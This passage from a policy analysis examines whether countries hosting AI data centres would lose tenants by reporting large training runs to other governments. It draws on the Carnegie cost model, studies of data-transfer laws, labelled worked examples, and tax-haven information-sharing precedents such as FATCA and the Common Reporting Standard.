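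Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This is the attacker's own explanation, and Iran was also firing at Gulf states that host American forces. But in April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

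Stargate UAE is the $30 billion first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Reuters reported in September, citing four unnamed sources, that the UAE would now probably spread the campus across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other measures under consideration, including interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites.

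G42, the Emirati company in charge, said the work was going as planned. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, and that an executive of a state-owned AI company said the work had never stopped. Both companies have an interest in reassuring investors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring the full $30 billion would cost $1.5 billion, if any insurer would cover that much.

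A host might hope that American data centres will bring American protection. Brookings considers this possible, since the United States could end up making new security commitments to defend clusters it depends on. But Iran's attacks in the Gulf suggest that hosting American data centres can also make a country a target. It is hard to tell how much the data centres mattered, because Iran had reason to attack countries with American bases anyway.

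The damage from an attack also depends on what the computers do. If a training run stops, the developer can continue it elsewhere from a saved copy, as long as it has enough chips. An attack on a cloud region that serves local banks and government offices immediately affects the host country's population.

### Four kinds of host

The importance of these gains and losses varies by country. In the next table, a gain depends on training if the host would lose it once developers trained their models elsewhere. A gain depends on silence if customers would leave once the host asked who they were or told other governments. The last two columns are judgements based on the evidence in this section.

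| Host | Main gains | Main losses | Depends on training | Depends on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-rich investors (UAE, Saudi Arabia) | Chips, ties with the United States, an industry other than oil | Risk of attack, loss of Chinese partners | Much of the income from foreign customers | Little, as far as the United States is concerned |
| Cool democracies with ample power (Norway, Finland) | A buyer for electricity | Less cheap power for others | Some, mainly at remote sites | Probably little |
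| Large markets (India, Brazil) | Better cloud services for local users, local business | Tax given up | Little, except for exports of computing | Little |
| Low-cost neighbours of a hub (Malaysia) | Construction, rent, electricity sales | Power, water, exposure to American rules | Work for distant customers | An unknown share of the rent |

The energy-rich investors differ from other hosts because they bring much of the money themselves. Brookings says that Gulf investors, particularly in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have used sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure. Both countries also offer cheap energy and permissive rules on where to build. President Trump announced agreements with them in May 2025. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the UAE's campus, at full capacity, could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now.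 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first phase alone could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The campus's other four gigawatts would therefore need customers abroad, and training suits distant customers well.

The UAE's deal for chips depends on convincing the United States that China is not benefiting, so hiding a Chinese tenant from the US would put the whole project at risk. But the deal gives the UAE no particular reason to tell France or Malaysia about a training run. A host in this position may share information with only one government.

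Norway and Finland can sell power to data centres without depending on them as much for their diplomatic position. Their cold weather is only a small advantage. According to the Carnegie financial model, cooling a 100-megawatt site costs only about $60 million more over its life in a hot climate than in Finland. Remote sites with cheap hydropower suit training, but Grimm thinks strict data and copyright laws make training difficult in Europe and expects demand there to come increasingly from inference. If so, Stargate Norway may mostly run models for European users, and Norway would lose little if developers trained their models elsewhere. Norway and Finland both signed the Paris call, and Finnish data centres already report their energy use under EU law, so neither country seems to attract customers by promising secrecy.

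India and Brazil have large populations that use cloud services, which gives companies a reason to build data centres there wherever they train their AI models. The World Bank lists both countries as regional hubs. Brazil and Mexico together buy a third of US exports of cloud services to developing countries.

India and Brazil have proposed data-centre tax breaks with different aims. In its budget of February 2026, the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services around the world. This would attract work that could easily go to another country, including training. In September 2025, the Brazilian government introduced its Redata scheme by provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The scheme suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to make at least 10%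 of their capacity available to the Brazilian market, among other conditions. Neither offer depends on hiding who the customers are, and a company that wants to serve Indians or Brazilians quickly needs data centres close enough to them.

Malaysia is the clearest case of a country taking over growth from a neighbouring data-centre hub. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land, water and electricity. According to Khaleej Times, the Malaysian state of Johor gained $35 billion in investment as a result. Some of the new data centres serve users in Singapore, who need them close by. GZERO Media (2026) notes that other Malaysian data centres are used to train models, which developers could do almost anywhere.

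American and Chinese companies both invested in Malaysia, partly because they saw it as neutral, as AMRO observes. Chinese companies could not import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in Malaysia. It is unclear how much they rented. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, explained that operators had not been required to disclose this before and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

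The closest thing to a figure comes from Mustaffa's anonymous source, who said operators may have reserved for Chinese clients half of the electricity they had contracted in advance. If so, staying silent about clients would be worth a great deal, but the estimate concerns future capacity and may not be typical. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little harm to the builders they follow, because these work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The US government already knows who those three companies are, though not necessarily who rents from them.

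Malaysian data centres' business with Chinese customers may have depended less on Malaysia not disclosing who the tenants were than on a gap in American law. The law restricted selling chips to China but generally not renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia. A Malaysian register of tenants would not have made those rentals illegal, but it would have shown the American government how many there were, and the government might then have acted sooner.

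Malaysia's silence now hurts some of the companies it used to help. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects could struggle to find funding if they depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with American rules.

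## Would a host lose business by asking questions?

Suppose Malaysia required operators to report who rents their chips for large training runs, how many chips and for how long, and then shared some of this information with other governments. Some tenants might move to a country without this requirement. Host countries compete for many of the same customers, so each may keep its rules loose for fear that the others will do so. This is the race-to-the-bottom argument, and in the worst case, the hosts all have less information without gaining any business.

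### Why tenants might leave

A training run is easy to move before it starts. At four bytes per token, the French company's 30 trillion tokens would take up about 120 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could send to another country in a little over a day. The finished model, at two bytes for each of its 550 billion parameters, would take about 15 minutes to send back. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that companies can move models across borders trivially, while the law on training them differs between countries. A developer can therefore look for a country whose rules suit it, train the model there, and bring it home afterwards.

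Moving may not add much to the rent either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged for H100-type chips in January 2026 and found prices within a 10% band in most of the countries they studied. These were prices for inference, and large customers negotiate their own, but as a rough guide, 10% of the French company's $138 million bill would be about $14 million. A company that was breaking a rule at home might pay that to keep its training run out of a government's records, and so might an honest company that feared a leak to its competitors.

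Developers have made this argument themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes it, cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage", meaning choosing a location for its looser rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. People who share this view add that compliance takes money away from building models and that the cost could ruin a start-up.

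Hosts have also seen business move to another country. Johor's boom began when Singapore stopped approving new data centres, though that was a much harsher measure than asking about tenants.

If a host such as Malaysia starts reporting alone, it may lose rent immediately, while every government that worries about secret training runs benefits from the information, including those that gave up nothing. A Malaysian minister could therefore want all hosts to report and still refuse to go first.

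### Why most might stay

A developer that leaves Malaysia has to find 32,000 available chips at another single site with enough power. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", and that anyone who can plug in a chip will find customers whatever the electricity costs. As long as that is true, the operator can rent the same chips to the next company waiting. Malaysia then loses only the difference between what the two tenants would pay, which may be nothing.

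A rival host can't quickly build data centres for the tenants who leave. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from project approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The rival would also need new chips, and the United States might refuse to license them for a country becoming known as a place to hide training runs.

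If the French company moved to another host, it would still have to notify the EU when selling its model in Europe, and the US government might still be able to get an American operator's records. China is not an obvious place to avoid regulation either, since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the idea of an unregulated "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth.

The paperwork itself should be cheap for an operator. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Ten people hired at $200,000 a year just to write reports would cost less than 0.1% of a year's revenue at that rate.

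Supporters of reporting go further and argue that a trusted host would gain customers. It might get chips more easily, and lenders might prefer its projects, as the Johor property consultant's remarks about funding suggest. This is the weaker half of their case, since a few remarks from people in the industry do not show how many customers would choose a host because it asks questions. Most customers probably care more about price and how soon the chips will be ready.

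### Fast permits and loose oversight

"Light regulation" can mean fast approvals or few questions about who uses the computers, though both sides sometimes treat these as one thing. A country can approve a building quickly and still ask who trains models in it. It can also never ask about the tenants, even if it takes years to approve a grid connection.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that American developers practise "jurisdictional arbitrage" by choosing sites in friendly states. The phrase resembles OpenAI's, but here it refers to building. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. UAE officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. France has prepared sites that already have land permits. These advantages don't indicate whether a developer will have to report a training run.

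The EU's AI Act applies in both Finland and Germany, yet Finland is among the more attractive of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, while Germany comes last, mainly because projects there take so long. A German government that wanted more data centres would gain far more from faster grid connections than from a looser AI law.

It also matters whether the host requires notice or permission. A notice that the operator files when the rental begins delays nobody. But if a developer had already rented 32,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour and had to wait 30 days for permission, the idle chips would cost it about $46 million, a third of the price of the whole run. The developer could avoid most of that cost by applying before the rental began, but a slow or unpredictable office would still give it a good reason to go elsewhere.

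### What the Carnegie model can show

The most detailed evidence here on what makes a location profitable is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for the Carnegie Endowment, published in June 2026. They modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For each country, they estimated the cost of equipment, construction, electricity and staff, as well as taxes and how long the site would take to open. They added up income and costs over twelve years, included the business's estimated value at the end, and discounted later income by about 6% a year. In the United States, the site would be worth roughly $10 billion.

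They then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the value that the American site would lose.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Opening delayed by one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks removed | $338 million |
| Opening delayed by three months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment removed | $61 million |

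A one-year delay costs about 5.5% of the site's value, more than any other change in the table, because chips sit idle instead of earning money and later income is worth less. These results support the view that speed matters more than cheap power or low taxes, and they suggest that a small administrative cost would hardly influence where a company builds.

But the same model shows why a host might fear losing tenants. A 5% increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue lowers the value at the same rate, permanently losing a little over 3% of revenue would hurt the operator as much as opening a year late. Losing 2% would cancel out the UAE's lead over the United States, which is 3.5% of the site's value. So if a reporting duty drove away even a few tenants and nobody replaced them, the loss could outweigh the advantages that governments work hardest to offer.

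The model cannot show whether tenants would leave, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the same revenue in every country and include no variable for AI oversight or reporting. Malaysia and Norway are not among their ten countries. They describe 100 megawatts as too small to train the most advanced models, although the French company's run would need less than half that. They call their conclusions tentative and trust the general pattern more than any single figure, since much of the data they need is confidential.

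They assume that operators will use new chips for training first and for inference later. If that is right, a host is most exposed to losing business just after its operators install new chips, when it depends most on training customers. As the chips age, more of the income comes from inference, whose customers have more reason to stay near their users.

### What happened after data-transfer laws

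The Carnegie model calculates what should be profitable. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) examines what companies built after governments tightened their laws on sending personal data abroad. Lehdonvirta also led the 2023 census of cloud regions.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta covered 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and rated each country's law on a seven-step scale, from no restriction to requiring official permission for every transfer. They used an AI model to read and rate the laws, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 20 laws in a random sample. By 2024, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the EU's. They compared how many data centres opened each year before and after a country passed such a law with how many opened in countries that had not yet passed one or never did.

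| Countries | Extra data centres per year | Compared with the average before the law |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | +21% |
| Economies with more consumer-facing industries | 1.3 | +33% |
| Economies with fewer consumer-facing industries | 0.1 | +3% |
| Higher-GDP countries | 1.0 | +22% |

The result for all countries together is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The increase of a third in consumer-facing economies is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers compared several groups, which makes it more likely that one of them would show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was significant only when they also capped the most extreme values, and then it was strong. They found no general fall in openings.

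It would be a mistake to conclude that rules attract data centres in general. A data-transfer law makes it harder to process data abroad, so a company with local customers may need a local data centre in order to comply. Kässi and Lehdonvirta describe this as a quota, a minimum share of computing that must take place at home:

average price = foreign price + (local price − foreign price) × local share

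Suppose an hour of computing costs $2.00 abroad and $2.20 at home. If the law raises the local share from 20% to 50%, the average price rises from $2.04 to $2.10. Companies then use less computing in total, perhaps 6% less if they are quite sensitive to price, but local use still more than doubles. A duty to report training runs has no such quota to keep the French company in Malaysia, so it would only give the company a reason to leave.

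The study also provides only weak evidence about the kind of movement that matters most for training. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that a stricter law in one country changed the number of openings in neighbouring countries, but they did not test for moves to distant regions. They consider such moves unlikely because users would notice the delay, an argument that holds for a bank's website but is weak for a training run. They also found that the laws had no effect on data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which is as easy to move as training. But mining doesn't use personal data, so the laws gave miners no reason to move.

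Kässi and Lehdonvirta do not separate AI training from other computing, and they note that stricter data laws could bring more data centres to a country while it still relied on foreign ones for the most advanced AI. Neither their study nor the Carnegie model measures how reporting duties affect training. Together they make it hard to believe that any new rule scares off the whole industry, but they do not show how many training customers would leave.

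### A worked example

Nobody has measured that number, so this example shows how a host's decision changes with it. All the figures are invented.

Three similar countries each earn 100 a year from data-centre tenants. If the United States stopped supplying one of them with chips, that country would lose 60 rather than the full 100, because the chips it already has would keep working for a while. Collecting and sharing reports costs 3. If one country shares while the others do not, it loses tenants worth 10.

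A country that goes first therefore gives up 13. If it refuses, it risks losing 60, so its expected loss is 60 multiplied by the chance of being cut off. Sharing pays when:

chance of cut-off × 60 > 13

The chance has to be above 13 ÷ 60, or about 22%.

Now suppose that both other countries already share. If the last one joins them, its tenants have nowhere else to go, so it loses only 2 instead of 10. If it stays out, it keeps its own tenants and attracts those who left the other two, worth 10 from each. Joining would therefore mean giving up 25: the 20 from new tenants, the 2 from its own, and 3 for administration. It will share only if the cut-off chance is more than 25 ÷ 60, or about 42%.

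The next table adds the case in between. It assumes that when the first country starts to share, the tenants who leave split evenly between the other two, and that they move again if their new host starts sharing too.

| Countries already sharing | Income if it refuses and keeps its chips | Income if it shares | Given up by sharing | Chance of cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87 | 13 | 22% |
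| One | 105 | 87 | 18 | 30% |
| Two | 120 | 95 | 25 | 42% |

If all three governments put the chance of a cut-off at 35%, two of them will share and the third will not, because it can expect 99 by refusing (120 minus 35% of 60) and only 95 by sharing. An agreement with two of the three hosts might look like good progress to other governments, but it could still miss the runs it was meant to find, since the tenants who most wanted to avoid a report would all be renting from the third.

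### Why the last host is the hardest to bring in

Economists have studied a similar problem with tax havens, countries that shelter foreigners' money from tax at home. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a high-tax country that pays two havens to close. In the model, some investors will use only one particular haven, while others choose whichever is cheaper.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tax at home is 30%, each haven has 10 units of money from loyal investors, and another 20 units go to the cheaper haven. A haven with no rival can charge almost 30% on 30 units and earn about 9. If there are two havens, competition for the 20 units pushes their fees down. Neither will charge less than 10%, because 10% of all 30 units is 3, and it can earn that much by charging only its loyal investors the full 30%. Competition therefore leaves each haven with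 about 3, and closing one roughly triples what the other can earn.

The last haven in this model gains from higher prices as well as new customers. The worked example for data centres includes only the gain from new customers. If the last host that asks no questions could also charge secretive developers more, it would be even harder to persuade.

Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that approaching havens one by one costs more than making a single offer to all of them that takes effect only if all accept. The same is true in the worked example. If an outside government paid the three hosts one by one to share, and each asked only for what it would give up at that moment, they would want 13, 18 and 25, or 56 in total. Under a joint agreement, each would give up only 5 (the 3 for administration and the 2 in lost tenants), so 15 would be enough. If the government instead threatened to cut off their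 chip supplies, a chance of just over 8% that it would do so would persuade each host to join. The offer must depend on everyone accepting, because then a host that refuses stops the whole agreement and attracts no tenants from the others.

A government that can't arrange a joint agreement has to choose the order in which it approaches hosts. Elsayyad and Konrad find it cheaper to start with the larger havens. In a later working paper on tax coordination, Konrad finds that full agreement is least likely when talks go country by country and leave the most unpredictable country until last. For data centres, these findings suggest starting with the hosts that have the most chips, and not postponing a difficult government because the others are easier to sign up.

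### What the result depends on

The percentages in the worked example change a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of cut-off needed if no rival shares | If both rivals share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 42% |
| A cut-off costs 90 instead of 60 | 14% | 28% |
| A cut-off also takes away the tenants gained from rivals | 22% | 31% |
| The last host gains 5 from its rivals instead of 20 | 22% | 17% |
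| A host that shares alone gains 10 from customers who want a trusted host | 5% | 42% |
| No host has room for another's tenants | 8% | 8% |

The last host is harder to bring in than the first only if it can gain more than 8 from its rivals. If it can gain only 5, it is easier to bring in than the first, because its own tenants have no other host that would take them without asking questions, and it gains little by holding out. The claim that the last host is harder to bring in therefore depends on many tenants caring enough about secrecy to move, and on the host having chips and power for them.

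The first host to share information could gain a reputation for trustworthiness that makes up for nearly all the business it loses by sharing. The same reputation wouldn't set the last host apart, because all the others would already have it.

The chance of a cut-off is also fixed in the example, though it could rise or fall. The United States might find it easier to punish one remaining host than three, but it might also hesitate if that host had become important to American companies.

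Tenants' expectations matter too. Konrad and Stolper's *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens* treats a haven's success as a coordination game between the haven and its investors. A haven with a lot of revenue can afford to resist foreign pressure, but it has that revenue only if many investors believe it will resist. A data-centre host could be in the same position. If developers expected Malaysia to give in within a year, those who wanted secrecy would not sign long contracts there, and Malaysia would have less to lose by giving in. A credible announcement of a reporting requirement could therefore weaken resistance to it before any rule took effect.

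The assumption that hosts have little spare capacity may be the one most likely to change. While chips and power are scarce, tenants who dislike a new rule have few places to go, because even a host that refuses to share information has little room for them. But Malaysia has approved far more capacity than it has built. If it and other hosts build what they have planned and demand does not keep up, each will have empty halls to fill with the others' tenants. Hosts would then stand to lose more money by agreeing on reporting than they do now.

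## What did it take to make tax havens share information?

Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and other tax havens used to earn money by keeping foreigners' bank accounts secret from the tax authorities in their home countries. Today most of them send those authorities account data every year. This change is the closest precedent for a country that hosts data centres starting to share information about their tenants.

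A bank knows who its customers are, much as a cloud operator does. The haven's government can order the bank to report on a foreign customer, but the customer's home country, which wants the report, has little power over the bank. French banks tell the tax office about the income French households earn on their savings, but when a household kept its savings in a Swiss bank, the tax office used to rely on what the household chose to declare.

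Governments first signed treaties to share information in response to individual requests. The United States then passed a law penalising foreign banks that didn't share information, and finally more than 100 countries began exchanging it automatically.

### Treaties that answered single requests

The OECD had urged havens to exchange information since the late 1990s, but most refused to sign treaties until the financial crisis left rich countries short of money. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened uncooperative havens with economic sanctions. The OECD listed 42 such havens and told each to sign at least 12 treaties. Within five days, every haven had promised to do so (Johannesen and Zucman, *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, 2014). By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

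Havens could agree so quickly because the treaties required little. France could ask Switzerland about a named taxpayer if it already had a well-documented suspicion, but not for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts. The United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts. A similar treaty on computing would let France ask Malaysia about a particular developer, but only if France already suspected the training run.

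Johannesen and Zucman tested what the treaties achieved. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, broken down by the owner's country. They could see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries agreed to exchange information, and compare that with the change for pairs of countries without a treaty.

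A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Companies own many of these deposits and had no reason to react, so the effect on tax evaders was probably larger. If evaders owned half of the money, they withdrew about 22% of their share.

Most of the money stayed in tax havens. Total deposits there remained at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but their distribution among havens changed. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, grew by 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. Each additional treaty that France signed with a haven raised French deposits by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France. In one case that became public, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

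The researchers checked whether the havens that signed treaties were losing business for some other reason. Deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not change in response to the treaties, so another cause is less likely. The evidence that money left these havens is more robust than the evidence that it moved to other havens. When the researchers allowed for separate yearly changes in each haven and each home country, they still found a modest fall in deposits but could no longer detect money moving to other havens.

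Treaties did not make account holders noticeably more honest either. French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland in 2011. Declarations rose across Europe in these years, but no faster in countries that had a treaty with Switzerland than in those without one.

### Which partners the havens chose

A haven with 12 treaties could have none with some 200 other countries and territories. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and these did not help any country collect tax.

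Bilicka and Fuest (2014), in *With which countries do tax havens share information?*, asked whether havens deliberately signed information-sharing agreements with countries whose residents hid little money there. They examined 565 agreements from 2008 to 2011. Since nobody can observe hidden money directly, they used investment and trade to measure how closely a haven was linked to each country. Havens with a free choice would avoid the countries whose residents hid the most money with them, while home countries with enough power would get treaties with the havens their residents used.

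On average, havens signed more agreements with countries to which they had stronger links, so they did not systematically choose irrelevant partners. But the effect was small, and the average haven had an agreement with only 2.36 of the five OECD countries that invested most in it, according to Bilicka and Fuest's 2012 working paper. Thirteen of the 44 havens had no agreement with their largest investor. Havens also seemed to sign fewer agreements once they had 12, although the researchers were unsure how robust this finding was.

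The working paper found only 33 agreements in which both parties were havens, far fewer than Johannesen and Zucman's count implies. It used a shorter list of havens and left out the double-taxation treaties that also provide for information exchange.

Small countries did well when they negotiated together. From 2006 the Nordic countries approached havens jointly to strengthen their position and save money. As a result, Greenland and the Faroe Islands each had 34 agreements, as many as Denmark and more than twice as many as the United States. Countries that want information from data-centre hosts but have no chips to withhold could also negotiate jointly.

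### The price of the last haven

The money that moved to less cooperative havens illustrates the problem Elsayyad and Konrad had described in theory. In the earlier example with two havens and a 30% tax at home, each haven earns about 3 while they compete, and the last one left would earn 9.

If an outside government pays the first haven 3 to close, that haven's 10 units of loyal money come home and yield 3 in tax, so the government breaks even. The other haven then collects higher fees from all the investors who can still use it, so closing it costs another 9. The government has now spent 12, which is all the tax it can collect on the 40 units that the two havens used to hold. A joint offer to both would have cost 6.

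In this model, a government that can only approach havens one after another would do better not to start. Elsayyad and Konrad also warn that early successes are a poor guide to whether a campaign will succeed, because the first havens require the smallest payments. Their model uses payments instead of threats, mainly to simplify the mathematics. With threats, the penalty would likewise have to rise, from more than 3 for the first haven to more than 9 for the last.

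### A 30% penalty on banks

The United States found a penalty that did not depend on how many havens had already agreed to share information. In 2010, after leaks and whistle-blowers revealed how widely Americans evaded tax abroad, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which took effect in 2014. Foreign banks must identify their American customers and report their accounts, and the data goes to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest, dividends or similar income from the United States must withhold 30% of the payment.

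A bank that received $100 million a year in such payments could lose $30 million of it, even if only a few of its customers were American. Few international banks could accept that loss or do without American investments. A bank in the last haven that refused to report would still face the 30% penalty, so its customers' money would be at greater risk from the penalty than money in a haven that had agreed to report.

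Many countries' secrecy laws prevented banks from complying, so governments signed agreements with the United States to remove the obstacle. By 2022 these agreements covered 113 countries, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. In many of these countries, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the United States.

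The United States gives much less information about foreigners' accounts in American banks. FATCA also left Americans some ways to avoid reporting. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) cites research which found that some Americans moved money into property and art, which banks do not report, and that more Americans gave up their citizenship.

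### Automatic exchange

Other governments wanted the same data about their own residents. In 2013 the G20 asked the OECD to design a common system, and a year later the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). A country joins by signing an agreement and passing a law that requires its banks to collect the data. The bank determines where each foreign customer is resident for tax and reports the account's balance and income to its own tax authority. Once a year, that authority sends the data to the customer's country of residence, which doesn't have to request it or suspect the customer of anything.

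The first countries began collecting data in January 2016 and exchanged it in September 2017. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, including those of the main offshore centres. FATCA had made joining easier, because banks that already searched their records for American customers could search for French or Danish ones more cheaply.

The CRS has no equivalent of the American 30% withholding penalty. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law-journal article, argues that adding one would bring in more countries and banks. Some pressure comes from blacklists instead. *Is Panama really your tax haven* (2018) found that the European Commission's lists included most of the secretive countries that mattered to EU members. It also argues that havens try not to activate automatic exchange with the countries whose residents use them most. They can do this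 because two countries exchange data only once both have agreed to.

Participants receive data only if they can also collect and send it. This excludes some poorer countries whose tax authorities lack the staff or secure systems to do so. According to Parrinello, some countries also chose not to share with developing countries. A haven without an income tax gains little from reciprocity because it has no use for reports on its residents' income abroad.

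In their published study, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that the CRS reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5%. They used quarterly data from the end of 2014 to September 2017 to compare havens with other countries before and after each one passed its CRS law. The Norwegian business school NHH's summary, *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021), puts the fall at about $45 billion. The working paper reported a much larger drop, 27.9%, when it left out EU member states, where an earlier European law on savings already applied.

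The United States has not joined the CRS, and foreign deposits there rose by about $55 billion. In the working paper, this was a 10.9% increase relative to other non-haven countries. The researchers could not follow individual accounts, so they cannot show that the money leaving havens went to America. They also measured the fall in haven deposits and the rise in American ones from different dates. But the pattern is what one would expect if some account holders were looking for the largest financial centre that did not report.

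Deposits are an incomplete measure of success, because money can stay in a haven even after the owner's tax authority learns about it. Parrinello reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen since the CRS began. In Denmark, however, automatic exchange may have closed about 70% of the gap between the tax residents owed on offshore wealth and the tax they paid. Malaysia could likewise report a training run without losing the tenant, as long as the tenant would rather be reported than move.

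Other countries may do less well than Denmark. Preliminary research by the EU Tax Observatory suggests that havens report about 40% less wealth than they hold. Parrinello also cites a 2023 study which found that strict enforcement by havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. Economic Policy's *Tackling tax evasion* summarises work by Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, who found that automatic exchange limited deposits by less sophisticated investors. Automatic exchange may have done less to stop people who could use trusts and shell companies.

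### Blacklists, trade bans and port inspections

The Financial Action Task Force inspired the proposals for a similar body for computing. It can put a country with weak controls on money laundering on a public "grey list", but it cannot fine the country. Foreign banks then examine payments from a listed country more closely, and some stop doing business there. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022 and left it in February 2024, after increasing investigations and fines.

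The list puts pressure on countries because banks act on it. A list of uncooperative data-centre hosts would likewise need companies, such as lenders, insurers or chip suppliers, to treat the listed countries differently. Such a list would have less effect on a country with little reputation or business to lose. North Korea and Iran, for example, have been on the task force's stricter "black list" for years.

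The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses trade restrictions instead. Its members may not trade these chemicals with a country outside the agreement unless that country can show that it follows the same rules. An outsider loses little while few countries belong, but it loses another supplier or customer each time a country joins, so the last country outside has the most to gain from joining. A tax haven, by contrast, has more to gain from staying out as others join, as in the earlier worked example for data centres.

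Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. The trade ban was only part of the reason, because richer countries also paid poorer ones to comply and companies developed substitute chemicals. But the ban shows that countries can design an agreement so that the benefit of staying out shrinks as more of them join.

Port inspections of ships show one way to work around an uncooperative government. Owners often register their ships in countries they have little connection to, such as Liberia or Panama. These "flags of convenience" once had a reputation for lax supervision. Since 1982, a group of mostly European port authorities has coordinated inspections of the foreign ships that visit its ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship, and the group publishes a rating for each flag. Ships under badly rated flags face more inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from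 the group's ports. Owners therefore have a reason to choose a well-run register. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have two of the largest registers, have had good ratings for years.

A ship has to enter a port to unload, but the French company can retrieve its model from Malaysia over a cable. The closest equivalent to a port is the market where a developer sells its model. The EU's notification rule applies to models sold in its market, so it misses models that companies keep for internal use.

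### Where data centres are easier

A bank in a new haven can take over an account within days, but a host country without spare chips and power would first have to build a site for a large training run, which usually takes about two years or more. Governments could learn about many of these sites early enough to include them in an agreement before they open.

Governments that host the computers would also have fewer companies to supervise than tax havens do. Parrinello describes research on leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries kept there, because the rules let it leave the reporting to investment funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Customers controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves. Few companies can rent out 32,000 chips in one place, so a government could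 examine the records of each. But a developer that owns its data centre would also be reporting on itself.

Cutting off access to new chips could be a penalty somewhat like FATCA's. A bank needs American payments every year, and a data centre needs new American chips every few years to stay competitive. In both cases, the United States can make refusal expensive without first persuading every other country. The 30% penalty is more immediate because it reduces a bank's income at once, while a host that loses access to new chips can keep renting out its old ones.

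### Where training runs are harder

Tax authorities all understand a bank balance in the same way, and they don't have to estimate it. In data from 16 countries that Parrinello describes, the average foreign account held $70,000. Training compute has no such agreed measure, and checks on it, such as estimates from electricity use, are much less precise.

Tax data can also arrive late and still be useful. Under the first CRS exchange, the home country's tax authority might not have learned of a January 2016 payment until September 2017, 20 months later, but it could still collect the tax with interest. If Malaysia reported the French company's 90-day run on that timetable, the model might already have been in use for more than a year by the time the report arrived. An exchange about training runs would therefore need a notice before a run starts or soon after, as well as a later record of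 what happened.

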